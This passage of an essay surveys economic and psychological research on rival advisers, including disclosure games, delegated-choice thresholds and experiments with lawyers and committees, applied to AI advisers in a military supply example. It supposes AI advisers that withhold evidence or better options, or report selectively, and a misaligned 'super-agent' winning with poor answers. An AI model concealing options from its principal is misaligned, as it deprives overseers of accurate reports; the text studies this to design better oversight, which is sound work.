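Showing evidence often takes staff time or risks exposing a secret source. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that when disclosure has such drawbacks, each additional adviser makes the others less willing to show what they have. An extra adviser can leave the judge worse off, even if its interests oppose the first adviser's.

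In the truck example, suppose Adviser One's report gives a figure of 60%, silence would leave the commander at 45%, and showing the report has a downside for Adviser One equivalent to 12 points. On its own, Adviser One would show the report because the 15-point gain exceeds the 12-point downside.

Now add Adviser Two, which has separate evidence and wants the estimate to be low. The commander knows this and allows for it. Adviser One believes 60% is about right, so it expects Adviser Two's evidence to move the commander's estimate towards 60% on average, say from 45% to 50%. Showing the report would now gain only 10 points, which is not enough to make it worthwhile, so Adviser One keeps quiet.

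In Kartik and colleagues' worked example, the judge estimates an unknown that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and loses the square of the error. With no evidence, the expected loss is 0.25. One adviser, who holds evidence 80% of the time, reduces it to 0.1864. Two opposed advisers reduce it only to 0.19, because each now shows only its most favourable kind of evidence. The example shows that adding an opposed adviser can hurt, but the harm is tiny and the example requires a high disclosure cost of 0.36, more than a third of what an adviser would gain by moving the judge from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other.

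A cost of concealment has the opposite effect. In January 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An adviser that risks such a penalty will hide a fact only if it is worse than what the judge would assume from silence. The adviser therefore expects a rival's evidence to lower the judge's opinion, which makes hiding less attractive. Each adviser then discloses more because of the other, and the judge always benefits from adding an adviser. If the costs of disclosing and concealing are equal and the advisers' evidence is independent, each discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

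In a debate with a fixed number of turns, revealing one fact takes a turn that could have been used to reveal another, which resembles a disclosure cost. The commander could try to outweigh this cost by penalizing concealment, for example by checking afterwards which files each AI adviser had read and marking down any adviser that withheld an important file.

Kartik and colleagues considered two opposed advisers who each have an independent chance of having seen the same piece of evidence, which is the case closest to two AI advisers reading the same intelligence. Even when disclosure has no cost, both disclose strictly less than they would alone. When neither speaks, the judge can't tell which of them is hiding something, so silence damages each of them less. Some judges would do better to hear either adviser alone. The problem goes away if the judge knows that both have seen the evidence,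 because one of them will want to show it whatever it contains. A commander who gives both advisers the same files therefore also has to be sure that both have read them.

### Choosing a winner from a few examples

A judge's lack of time also limits how much rival advocates can help. In Milgrom's model, when the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Two advocates would do the same, and each side of almost any dispute can find a few good examples.

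Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, asked how a judge could still pick the right side. In their running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite biases know every case. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more and has time to check only four cases from each. Both economists can supply four genuine cases, so asking for them doesn't show the politician which side is right.

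The politician can solve this by making an arbitrary demand, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has no bearing on wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to be able to meet the demand.

A more systematic version is to announce a random ranking of everything the economists could submit and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked entry. If each submitted one case, the side with 32 would hold the top-ranked case 80% of the time. If each submitted a set of four, that side would have 35,960 possible sets and the other would have 70, so under a random ranking of sets the right side would hold the top-ranked one about 99.8% of the time.

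If the economists know each other's cases, the politician can do even better as the imbalance grows by highlighting a random selection of entries in advance and favouring those. Designing a perfect rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer showed that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in polynomial time for every case.

These rules favor the side with more evidence, which isn't always the side with the better plan. The only evidence for the corridor might be one message from the enemy's commander, while Adviser One could cite dozens of successful convoys. The judge also has to know in advance what kinds of evidence might appear and how likely each situation is, so the method works much better for settling disputes between known options than for finding new ones.

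### Paying for both sides of the case

So far, the advisers have either had their facts already or could get them without effort. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that if advisers have to search for facts, a judge may get more information from two biased advisers than from one neutral one.

As Beniers and colleagues describe the model, a decision-maker can choose plan A, plan B or the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. If evidence turns up for only one plan, that plan is the best choice, and otherwise the status quo is. Searching takes effort that the decision-maker can't verify, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

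A single investigator has a weak incentive to search both sides, because opposite findings cancel out and leave the investigator no better off than finding nothing. Suppose a search for evidence on either side takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo. One search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching the other side too raises that chance by only 8 percentage points, to 48%, so the bonus has to be at least 12.5 units to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the decision-maker pays an average of 6 units for 2 units of work. An investigator that sees its first result before starting the second search would still stop after a success.

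With two advocates, each is paid only if its own plan wins. When both search, each wins 24% of the time, and an advocate that doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about 4.2 units is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile, and the average total payment is 2 units, which equals the cost of the two searches.

An AI system in training doesn't need wages, so the saving matters less here. The strength of the incentive still matters, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. The second search raises the neutral system's chance of a reward by 8 percentage points, while searching raises an advocate's chance by 24.

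Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods and found that timing complicates the arrangement. If the advocate for A finds evidence early, the advocate for B can at best restore the status quo, which earns it nothing, so it stops searching. The decision-maker then has to reward the status quo too, which means paying the advocates more than enough to compensate them for their effort. Having them search one after the other avoids much of that expense, but it takes longer or leaves less time for each search, and either would be difficult for a commander who has to supply a cut-off town.

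Both advocates in this model have a cause fixed in advance, and nobody is paid for finding a third plan. An advocate who is paid only if the airlift wins has good reason to look for evidence about air defences, but no reason to look for a corridor.

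## When rival advisers put forward withheld options

An adviser has a reason to look beyond a fixed cause if it is rewarded whenever the judge adopts its plan. Economists and computer scientists call this arrangement delegated choice. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) sets out the basic version, in which an adviser privately knows which options are available and proposes one. The judge can verify how good that option is but doesn't know what else the adviser could have proposed. The judge can influence the proposal only by deciding in advance which options to accept.

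*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same family of models to AI, on the grounds that an AI agent may report selectively to advance its own objective.

A debater gains the same from any win, but an adviser in these models also cares which option the judge adopts. Suppose Adviser One gains 10 if the commander adopts its road convoy, 6 for its airlift, 3 for its corridor and 1 for anything else it proposes. It gains nothing if the commander refuses its plan or adopts someone else's. Adviser One will then look for the plan it likes best among those the commander would accept.

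### Refusing anything below a threshold

The commander can get a better plan than the road convoy even without a rival adviser. Suppose the commander announces in advance that they will refuse any plan worth less than 50. That rules out the road convoy (40) but leaves the river route (55), the airlift (60) and the corridor (80). Adviser One likes the airlift best of these three, so the commander gets 60. A threshold of 70 would have led to the corridor, but at 90 the commander would have refused every plan.

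To set a threshold, the commander needs some idea of how good the best plan is likely to be, but doesn't need to have thought of negotiating. A threshold is therefore more useful against omitted options than suspicion of an adviser's silence, which works only if the judge knows what the adviser might be leaving out.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, proved that a well-chosen threshold secures, on average, at least half the value of the best option the adviser has found, however badly the adviser's interests clash with the judge's. One threshold that works is the median value of the best option, which the best option is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Call it *θ*, let *x*ᵢ be the value of option *i* to the judge, and let *x*\* be the value of the best one. The best option can't be worth more than *θ* plus the total amount by which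 all the options exceed *θ*, so

$$E[x^*] \;\le\; \theta + \sum_i E[(x_i-\theta)^+]$$

where the plus sign means that options below *θ* count as zero. The judge can expect at least half of each term on the right:

- Half the time, at least one option passes the threshold. The adviser would rather have a plan adopted than none, so it proposes one that passes, and the judge gets at least *θ*.
- For any given option, there is at least a 50% chance that all the others fall short. If that option passes when the others don't, the adviser has nothing else to propose, and the judge gets the full amount by which it exceeds *θ*.

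This argument doesn't depend on the adviser's preferences, so the guarantee holds even for the worst possible adviser, provided the options' values are independent of each other. Kleinberg and Kleinberg adapted the proof from a problem about a gambler who sees offers one at a time and must take each or lose it for good. The adviser's favourite option corresponds to the first offer to arrive.

No rule can guarantee the judge more than half of what choosing freely among the options would be worth. Suppose the adviser always has a safe plan worth 1, which it prefers, and a long shot worth 100 one time in a hundred and almost nothing otherwise. A judge who accepts the safe plan will always be offered it, and gets 1. A judge who refuses it gets the long shot, which is also worth about 1 on average. Choosing freely between the two would be worth almost 2 on average. The guarantee rises to about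 63% if what the adviser likes is unrelated to what the judge likes. With many options, it approaches 75% if the judge can also see how much the adviser stands to gain and can be stricter about the plans that benefit the adviser most.

Each of these percentages is measured against the best option the adviser has found, so if Adviser One has never considered talking to the enemy, no threshold will make it offer a corridor.

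### Why the commander has to refuse some good plans

With a threshold of 70, the adviser proposes the corridor, but the town would get nothing if the airlift were the best plan available. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in the working version of their paper, showed that the judge should nevertheless refuse some plans that are better than nothing whenever the adviser might have more than one to choose from. Suppose a commander accepts any plan that is better than nothing, then raises the threshold slightly. The commander loses little by rejecting the plans that no longer pass, because they were barely worth having. But one of them may have been the adviser's favourite, and the adviser then has to propose another plan that passes, which is usually worth a good deal more.

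The judge should generally be stricter with an adviser that has more options to choose from. In one of Armstrong and Vickers's examples, an option's value to the judge is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than doing nothing. For the options the adviser likes most, the judge should demand a value of at least 0.33 if the adviser has two options on average, and 0.71 if it has ten. By the same reasoning, the judge should hold an AI planner that generates dozens of plans to a higher standard than a staff that generates three.

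The rule works only if the judge sticks to it. If Adviser One reports that it has nothing worth 70, a commander with a hungry town will be tempted to take the airlift after all, and an adviser that foresees this has no reason to mention the corridor. A high bar can also discourage an adviser from searching. In Armstrong and Vickers's model where the adviser has to work to find options, the judge sometimes does best to accept even a few harmful ones to keep the adviser looking.

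They also considered the more obvious remedy of demanding several proposals. If the judge knew that the adviser had exactly two options and could freely inspect both, the judge could insist on seeing both and pick the better one. This fails when the judge doesn't know how many options exist, or when the adviser can invent extra ones. A company with one real merger in mind could make up a second that is slightly worse for everyone, as Adviser One could by splitting its road convoy in two.

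### A rival's best option as a threshold

All of this assumes that the commander has a fair idea of how good the options tend to be. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in their survey of the field, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, write that a judge who deals with the same adviser many times can learn this from experience. But they also note that, with a single adviser, no rule guarantees a judge who lacks this knowledge any fixed share of the best option's value. A commander who has never relieved a town before is in roughly that position.

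A second adviser can make up for the missing knowledge. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, studied a judge who asks each of several advisers for one option and adopts the best. The winning adviser gets whatever that option is worth to it, and the others get nothing. If the advisers know each other's options, the judge always gets an option at least as good as the second-best adviser's best option, where advisers are ranked by the best option each holds.

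For the proof, suppose Adviser One won with a plan worth less to the commander than the best plan Adviser Two holds. Adviser Two gets nothing for losing, so it would have done better to offer its best plan and win. That outcome is therefore unstable, and Adviser One has to offer a plan worth at least as much to the commander as Adviser Two's best. Adviser One picks its favourite among the plans that meet this standard.

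The table shows what happens in the supply example if Adviser One knows all six plans and the commander sets no threshold.

| Adviser Two's best plan | What Adviser One does | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Night convoy (30) | Offers the road convoy | 40 |
| River route (55) | Offers the airlift | 60 |
| Airlift (60) | Offers the airlift if it wins ties, otherwise the corridor | 60 or 80 |
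| Corridor (80) | Offers the corridor, or loses to it | 80 |

If Adviser Two's best plan is the river route, Adviser Two's presence has the same effect as a threshold of 55, but nobody has to estimate the number. The corridor stays hidden because the airlift is enough to beat the river route. The commander will hear about the corridor if Adviser Two also knows of it, or if the commander adds a threshold of 70, which can be used alongside a rival adviser. The corridor can also be revealed if Adviser Two has only the airlift, provided the commander announces beforehand that Adviser Two wins ties. Breaking ties with a coin toss would be a mistake, because an adviser might then settle for a poor plan with some chance of winning.

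The guarantee is quite strong when both advisers have plenty of options. Suppose each has three, and each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the judge. On average, the best of the six is worth about 86, and the other adviser's best option is worth about 64. With ten options each, the averages are about 95 and 87.

An important assumption is that an adviser gets nothing when someone else's plan wins. That is true of a research team competing for a grant, but often not of a staff adviser. If Adviser Two wants the airlift and doesn't care who proposes it, it will let Adviser One's airlift win, even if it could have won by proposing the corridor. So the commander has to reward Adviser Two for having its own plan adopted, by enough to outweigh any preference it has about how the town gets its supplies.

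### When one adviser knows far more than the rest

The first row of the table shows when a rival helps least. If Adviser Two knows of nothing better than the night convoy, Adviser One can offer the road convoy, just as it would alone. Hajiaghayi and colleagues call an adviser a "super-agent" if its worst option beats everything the others have, in which case the others make no difference. A super-agent could hold one excellent option and one nearly worthless option that still beats its rivals' plans, and offer the second. The judge then loses almost all of the possible gain without a threshold, but a well-chosen threshold restores the single-adviser guarantee of half.

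This is a serious limit for AI advisers, because a commander might naturally ask an older system, or a tired human staff, to check the plans of a much stronger system. Such a rival might argue against the road convoy but be unable to suggest a better option.

### When the advisers have to guess

The guarantee also depends on the advisers knowing each other's options. If they don't, each has to weigh how much it would gain from a plan against the chance that the plan wins.

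Suppose Adviser One thinks there is a 70% chance that Adviser Two will offer something worse than the road convoy. Offering the road convoy is then worth 7 to Adviser One on average (70% of 10), while the airlift can't be worth more than 6, so it gambles on the road convoy. If Adviser Two reasons the same way and gambles on a poor plan of its own, both gambles become more reasonable. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare this to a sealed-bid auction, where bidders offer less than the item is worth to them, hoping nobody else bids high.

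They proved that when the advisers gain most from the options that serve the judge worst, there are cases in which every adviser proposes its worst option for the judge and none would gain by changing only its own proposal. The advisers in these cases are equally able, so matching their abilities doesn't solve the problem. The judge can lose more when each adviser has more options, because the gap between an adviser's best and worst options for the judge grows.

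Uncertainty can also help the judge. If Adviser One thinks there is a 60% chance that Adviser Two will offer the corridor, and that it will otherwise offer the river route, the airlift is worth only 2.4 to Adviser One (40% of 6). The corridor is worth 3 as long as Adviser One wins ties, so Adviser One offers the corridor. Each adviser's choice depends on what it expects of the other, and a commander could try to influence this by choosing a rival known for finding good plans.

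Debate has an advantage here. If Adviser One earned 10 for any win, it would have no reason to gamble on the road convoy. Rewarding only the win removes the conflict that produces the bad outcomes, as long as the system actually cares about winning rather than about convoys.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues found a more hopeful result for advisers who have to guess. If their preferences are unrelated to the judge's, the judge can get the best option any adviser has found, as long as each adviser accepts a somewhat worse outcome than it could get. With many advisers, each adviser gives up at most about 0.39 on a scale where its favourite possible outcome is worth 1. But the same formula gives a limit of 0.86 for two advisers, so the result offers little reassurance when an adviser has only one rival.

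Having more advisers also helps because the judge has more options to draw on. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) found that the judge's result approaches the best possible as the number of advisers grows, but largely not because the advisers compete directly. A judge who sets a minimum value for acceptable options can get much of the same gain. Suppose there are 20 options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. A judge who demands at least 86 will get an acceptable option about 95% of the time, and so will get at least 82 on average, whether one adviser holds all 20 options or ten advisers hold two each.

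Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, applied this kind of model to language models. Several models each generate a set of candidate answers to a reasoning problem and submit one, and another model, the judge, ranks the submissions. Over repeated rounds, each model shifts towards answers that rank well and that it often generates. On a range of reasoning benchmarks, the method did better than single models and other ways of combining answers. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for the same total number of candidates, several models can do at least as well as one. Their proof assumes that the models are similar and their preferences aren't opposed to the judge's. They warn that a misaligned super-agent could otherwise win with very poor answers.

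In these experiments, a model's "preference" was only its tendency to repeat an answer. No model had an incentive of its own to withhold a good answer, so the results are better evidence that pooling several searches helps than that rival advisers can correct a biased one.

### The time it takes to examine proposals

Each additional adviser gives the judge another plan to examine. Hajiaghayi and colleagues give the example of a person who wants ten candidate solutions to a task, each of which takes a worker five minutes to find. One worker needs 50 minutes and submits one solution, while five workers need only 10 minutes but submit five. Using five workers is faster overall if the judge can examine each solution in under ten minutes. This time saving matters less with AI planners like those in the Air Force's trial, which produced plans in under a minute, because almost all the time would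 go to examining the plans.

If the judge can examine only some of the proposals and picks them at random, the guarantee weakens quickly, because an adviser can win with a mediocre plan when the judge misses the better ones. With five advisers who know each other's options, a judge who examines all five proposals gets at least the second-best adviser's best option. A judge who examines four is guaranteed only the third-best adviser's best option, and one who examines two is guaranteed only the weakest adviser's. A commander with time to read two plans may therefore do better to invite two strong advisers than to invite five and read two plans at random.

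The models so far assume that the judge can see what a proposed option is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a single adviser can lie about an option's value, and the judge has to pay to check it. If only one of 100 plans is any good, a judge without an adviser would have to inspect about 50 on average to find it. An adviser could point to the good plan, and the judge would then inspect only that one. But if inspection is expensive enough, the judge would do better to pick a plan without inspecting any than to always inspect the adviser's choice.

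The judge can either consult the adviser and inspect its proposal or do without the adviser. If consulting is free, choosing the approach with the better expected result gives the judge at least a third of what the best possible rule would achieve. This guarantee rises to half if every option costs the same to inspect. However, the judge in this model already has a list of all the options, so the result concerns false claims about listed options, not omitted ones.

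### Choosing a rival for its plans

Opposed interests can be enough to bring out withheld facts, but not omitted options, because a rival protects the commander only up to the value of the best plan it could propose. If a determined critic of the road convoy knows only about the night convoy, the commander still gets only 40. A liaison officer who has spoken to the enemy's negotiators and wants credit for a successful plan could raise that to 80, even without any quarrel with Adviser One.

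## What human advocates bring to light in courts, committees and experiments

People in opposing roles may do better or worse than models of delegated choice predict, because they can look for new material, come to believe their own side, or misjudge what will win. Experimenters have measured the facts that reached the judge, the options people considered, and the quality of the final choice. Very few counted the options, although that count matters most when a plan like the negotiated corridor is missing from them.

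### How hard lawyers search

A traditional defence of American courts is that two partisan lawyers will uncover more of the truth than neutral investigators would. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, with 104 first-year law students playing lawyers in an invented criminal case. Two old friends had quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

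On five occasions, the students could buy facts from the experimenters with points that they had reason to save. Each extra fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student also learned which kind of opponent they faced. The experimenters controlled how many of the facts favoured each student's side.

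| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by a partisan facing a partisan | Facts bought by a neutral lawyer facing another |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched significantly harder than neutral lawyers only when the evidence was against them. The other differences could easily be due to chance. If 25% of the facts favour one side and 75% favour the other, the averages add up to 44.5 purchases for two partisans, only slightly more than the 42.5 for two neutral lawyers.

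The judge didn't get more facts either. Pairs of partisan lawyers presented 18 or 19 different facts on average and neutral pairs about 20, a difference that could again be chance. But partisanship did change the balance of those facts. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, and when the evidence was evenly split, their biases cancelled out. When it was split 25 to 75, the judge saw a split of about 36 to 64, because the side with the weaker case had collected more facts in its favour. Neutral lawyers passed on roughly the split they had found.

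Lind and colleagues think this tilt towards the weaker side may protect against unlucky early evidence. An advocate who keeps searching for evidence corrects the picture if the first facts are unrepresentative, but distorts it if they are representative. A commander whose first reports all favour the road convoy, perhaps because the staff has run many convoys and few airlifts, would want the airlift's advocate to keep searching. But if the convoy really is better, the search makes the airlift look better than it is.

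This experiment measured only facts, and no judge gave a verdict. Every fact came from a set the experimenters had written. Some students had no real opponent, so the researchers paired lawyers afterwards, and nobody could respond to what the other side had found. There were only two possible answers, guilty or not guilty, and both were obvious from the start.

### Facts that only one side knows

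An opponent can expose a hidden fact more easily if it suspects the fact exists. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) reports several years of experiments comparing procedures controlled by the parties with procedures controlled by the judge. The experiments measured both the hidden facts that came out and the accuracy of the decision. The judge-controlled procedure did better when information was private to one party, while the party-controlled procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated, so that each had some idea of what the other knew.

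A strict rule against lying supported both procedures. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) write in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* that auditors checked the evidence, and a party caught embellishing or falsifying it lost everything it could have earned. AI advisers don't normally work under such a rule.

If only Adviser One has read the report on the enemy's air defences, these results suggest that the commander should question Adviser One closely instead of relying on a rival. If both advisers have read the same files, a rival looks more useful. Neither approach does much about the corridor unless the commander or the rival has thought of talks.

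Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four experimental studies that compared how well the two legal systems find facts, including the one by Block and colleagues.

### Competing senders in the laboratory

Economists have also tested the disclosure theories by paying people to play the adviser and the judge. In theory, a judge who treats silence as bad news can make even a single adviser reveal everything. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) gave each adviser a number from 1 to 5, which the adviser could show or hide but not falsify. The judge then guessed the number. Judges earned more for accurate guesses, and advisers earned more when the guesses were high.

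The experiment had 173 participants and ran for 30 rounds. Some judges faced one adviser, while others faced two, each with their own number, and picked the adviser they preferred. That adviser had a 75% chance of being the one paid that round, so both had a reason to want the judge to prefer them. The table gives the share of advisers who showed their number.

| Number | One adviser | Two competing advisers |
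|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

The theory predicts that advisers will always disclose a number above 1, with or without a rival. Competition brought advisers closer to that, mostly for middling numbers, but those with a 2 still hid it more often than not.

Sheth's judges guessed hidden numbers no better with two competing advisers than with one. They earned more with two mainly because the advisers hid fewer numbers. A tired commander may therefore benefit from a rival adviser without learning to be suspicious. But the judges always knew that a number existed and that it lay between 1 and 5.

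Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, set up a sharper conflict between adviser and judge. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the judge had to guess the colour of one drawn at random. The adviser earned money only if the judge guessed red. The adviser could choose an accurate detector, no detector, or a noisy one that reported "red" for every red ball and for 20% of blue ones. The noisy detector reports "red" 44% of the time and is right in 68% of those cases, so a sensible judge guesses red when it does. An adviser working alone therefore does best with the noisy detector, and most advisers working alone chose it.

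Wu and Ye then added a second adviser who earned money only if the judge guessed blue. This adviser could see the first adviser's detector and result before choosing either an accurate detector or one biased towards blue. In theory, the first adviser should now switch to the accurate detector, because the second would exploit a less accurate one.

The judges learned more and earned more, but they still got far less than full information. First advisers chose the noisy detector less often, though it was still their most common choice. Most of the improvement came from what the second advisers added, not from better behaviour by the first. The threat of a rival was weak because rivals and judges made mistakes, and in practice first advisers earned as much from the noisy detector as from the accurate one.

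That matters for free-answer debate, where Adviser One proposes the corridor unprompted only if it expects to lose by proposing anything worse. If AI systems behave like these participants, a commander should rely on what Adviser Two brings up and not expect much from Adviser One's fear of losing. But systems that have been through thousands of practice debates may foresee defeat better than people who spent an afternoon in a laboratory.

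In both of those experiments, the advisers could hide information but could not lie. Albertazzi and colleagues let advisers lie. Two advisers saw the same number, which could be positive or negative, and the judge had to guess its sign. One adviser always wanted the judge to guess positive, and the other always wanted negative. Either could misreport the number, but bigger lies cost more. Judges who heard both advisers were on average no better informed than judges who heard one, and two advisers together spent about twice as much on lying as one adviser did. In theory, judges could have learned the truth from either one adviser or two.

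Albertazzi and colleagues found mixed results in earlier experiments too. In some, judges learned more from two advisers than from one, while others showed no gain. In one experiment by Agranov and colleagues (2023), competition made sellers lie more often and buyers more trusting. On this evidence, a rival helps more reliably when the judge can verify what advisers present, as disclosure theory assumes.

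### Facts scattered around a committee

Decisive facts can go unshared even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose three officers have to choose between the road convoy and the airlift. All three know the same two points in favour of the convoy, and each knows a different point in favour of the airlift. Each officer therefore prefers the convoy, two points to one, although together they know three points in favour of the airlift. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

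Discussion often fails to reveal facts that only one person knows. If each of three officers has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has an 88% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 50% chance. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that people also use meetings to negotiate over what they already prefer, and that once they agree, new information seems pointless. Researchers had tried asking groups to collect all the facts before anyone stated a preference, holding members accountable for the decision, and warning them that they had been given different information. None of these reduced the bias towards facts that everybody knew.

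Greitemeyer and colleagues had groups of three choose among three options, and assigned each member to argue for one of them regardless of their own opinion. The members rotated so that everyone argued for every option. Without rotation, a member who knew of a drawback to their assigned option would keep quiet about it.

Groups with advocates brought up more facts of both kinds than groups that talked freely. Over four decisions in a row, the advocates also mentioned more and more of the facts that only one member knew, which didn't happen in free discussion. But their groups' decisions did not get significantly better with practice, so people evidently don't always use the facts that are mentioned.

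The rotation would be easy to copy with AI advisers, since a commander could have each one argue for the road convoy and then for the airlift. But rotation would not have produced the corridor as an option, because Greitemeyer and colleagues designed the procedure for decisions in which the options are fixed beforehand. They measured facts and final choices.

They also describe an experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2005) with a more hopeful result. Groups whose members disagreed before the discussion were more likely to find the best option, even when no member had favoured it at the start. Two officers who argue for the convoy and the river route might therefore end up choosing the airlift, provided it is on the list, because the argument makes them examine the evidence more thoroughly.

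### Taking a side and coming to believe it

Rotation is also meant to stop people from identifying too closely with one option. This danger is well documented among lawyers. In an experiment described in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), people investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. Although all were told to be fair and objective, they judged the case in favour of their own side and wanted that side to win. In a related study, the more people wanted to win, the more they distorted the evidence.

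Spamann (2020) found in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that the bias sets in quickly and is hard to remove. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, lists distortions in how people in adversarial roles interpret evidence, what they believe and how they judge.

In Lind and colleagues' study, law students acting as partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable evidence when their opponent was also a partisan. If this effect is real, they probably misread the evidence. Students who overestimated how much of it favoured them also tended to give the judge more facts that impartial raters had rated as unfavourable to their side. This mistake helped the judge a little, but an advocate who overrates a plan also has less reason to keep looking for a better one.

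Groups seem to search for information more fairly when their members really disagree than when someone has been told to disagree. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one dissented. Some groups also had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to criticise the group's preference. Groups tend to look mainly for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. The groups' confidence partly explained the difference.

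Two copies of one AI model told to take opposite sides resemble the devil's advocate more than the real dissenter. The comparison is loose, since nobody in the experiment was a copy of anybody else, but it is a reason to prefer advisers with different training or sources. The study measured which information groups looked for, and its groups also chose among options they were given.

### Whether a second description cancels the first

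An adviser can also steer a choice by describing an option favourably. A convoy that gets 60% of its trucks through also loses 40% of them, and people often react differently to the two descriptions, which political scientists call frames.

In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) gave participants problems in which a change of wording normally changes people's choices. Some participants also saw the opposite wording, and others discussed the problem with people who had seen that wording. Both weakened the effect of the wording and often eliminated it.

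Chong and Druckman (2007) got a less tidy result with political issues in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. Competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it, and the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. A weak reply to a strong description may therefore achieve little, even if the rival repeats it often. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they separated the competing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave too much weight to the last one they heard, which is a reason for a commander to hear both advisers in one sitting.

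These experiments measured people's opinions of proposals already in front of them, and describing the road convoy more fairly doesn't add a plan to the commander's list.

### Multiple advocacy around a president

Alexander George, a political scientist, took the problem of missing options more seriously than most of the experimenters did. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that US presidents should hear senior officials who hold different views argue the matter out, with a neutral aide, the custodian, to keep the contest fair. He set three conditions:

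- The advocates must not be badly unequal in information, analytical support, influence or skill at bargaining.
- The president must take part, in order to monitor and regulate the debate.
- There must be enough time for real argument.

George also listed ways that advice to presidents goes wrong, and two of them involve omitted options. Advisers may disagree in front of the president without covering the full range of options, or an unpopular option may have no advocate. The custodian's duties therefore included bringing in new people to argue for unpopular options. In the supply example, the custodian would notice that both advisers were soldiers with trucks and aircraft, and would send for someone who had dealt with the enemy's negotiators.

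I. M. Destler's reply in the same journal issue was about the scheme's limits and drawbacks. Some are easy to see in a cut-off town, where time is short and a commander who has to supervise a debate can't spend those hours on anything else. AI would make George's first condition much easier to meet, because two advisers can have the same files and computing power. But it doesn't supply the custodian, who needs a broad enough view of the problem to notice that an option has no advocate, and that view is much of what the commander lacked.

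George based his conditions on his reading of past successes and failures in American foreign policy. He did not measure how often multiple advocacy produces an option that would otherwise have been missing.

### The few experiments that counted options

Management researchers came closest to measuring this when they compared two ways of challenging a plan. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks the plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, somebody draws up a counterplan based on opposite assumptions, and the group hears the case for both plans. Cosier considers the required counterplan the fundamental difference between the two methods, and suggests that the benefits may be available without one.

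Most of this research measured the quality of group decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using either method made better recommendations than groups that worked by consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the experience. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method did significantly better than their own members' average, while consensus groups did not. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite a 1990 review by Schwenk for the general conclusion that structured conflict improves group decisions. They also point out a weakness in the typical experiment, which gave every member the same information. The improvement may therefore come from people making better use of what they already knew.

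Studies disagree on which method is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports the opposite, and also that devil's advocacy took longer. Groups whose members tended to think in simpler terms made worse recommendations with a devil's advocate than the other groups did, and their members participated less equally.

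In two experiments that counted alternatives, a devil's advocate's critique led people to propose more options than dialectical inquiry did, even though dialectical inquiry supplies a second plan by design. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk (1984) asked people to propose strategies for a company after they had received an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on video. People who read the critique proposed more strategic alternatives than people who read either of the other two. Unlike dialectical inquiry, the critique also reduced the influence of an expert report on people's final recommendations.

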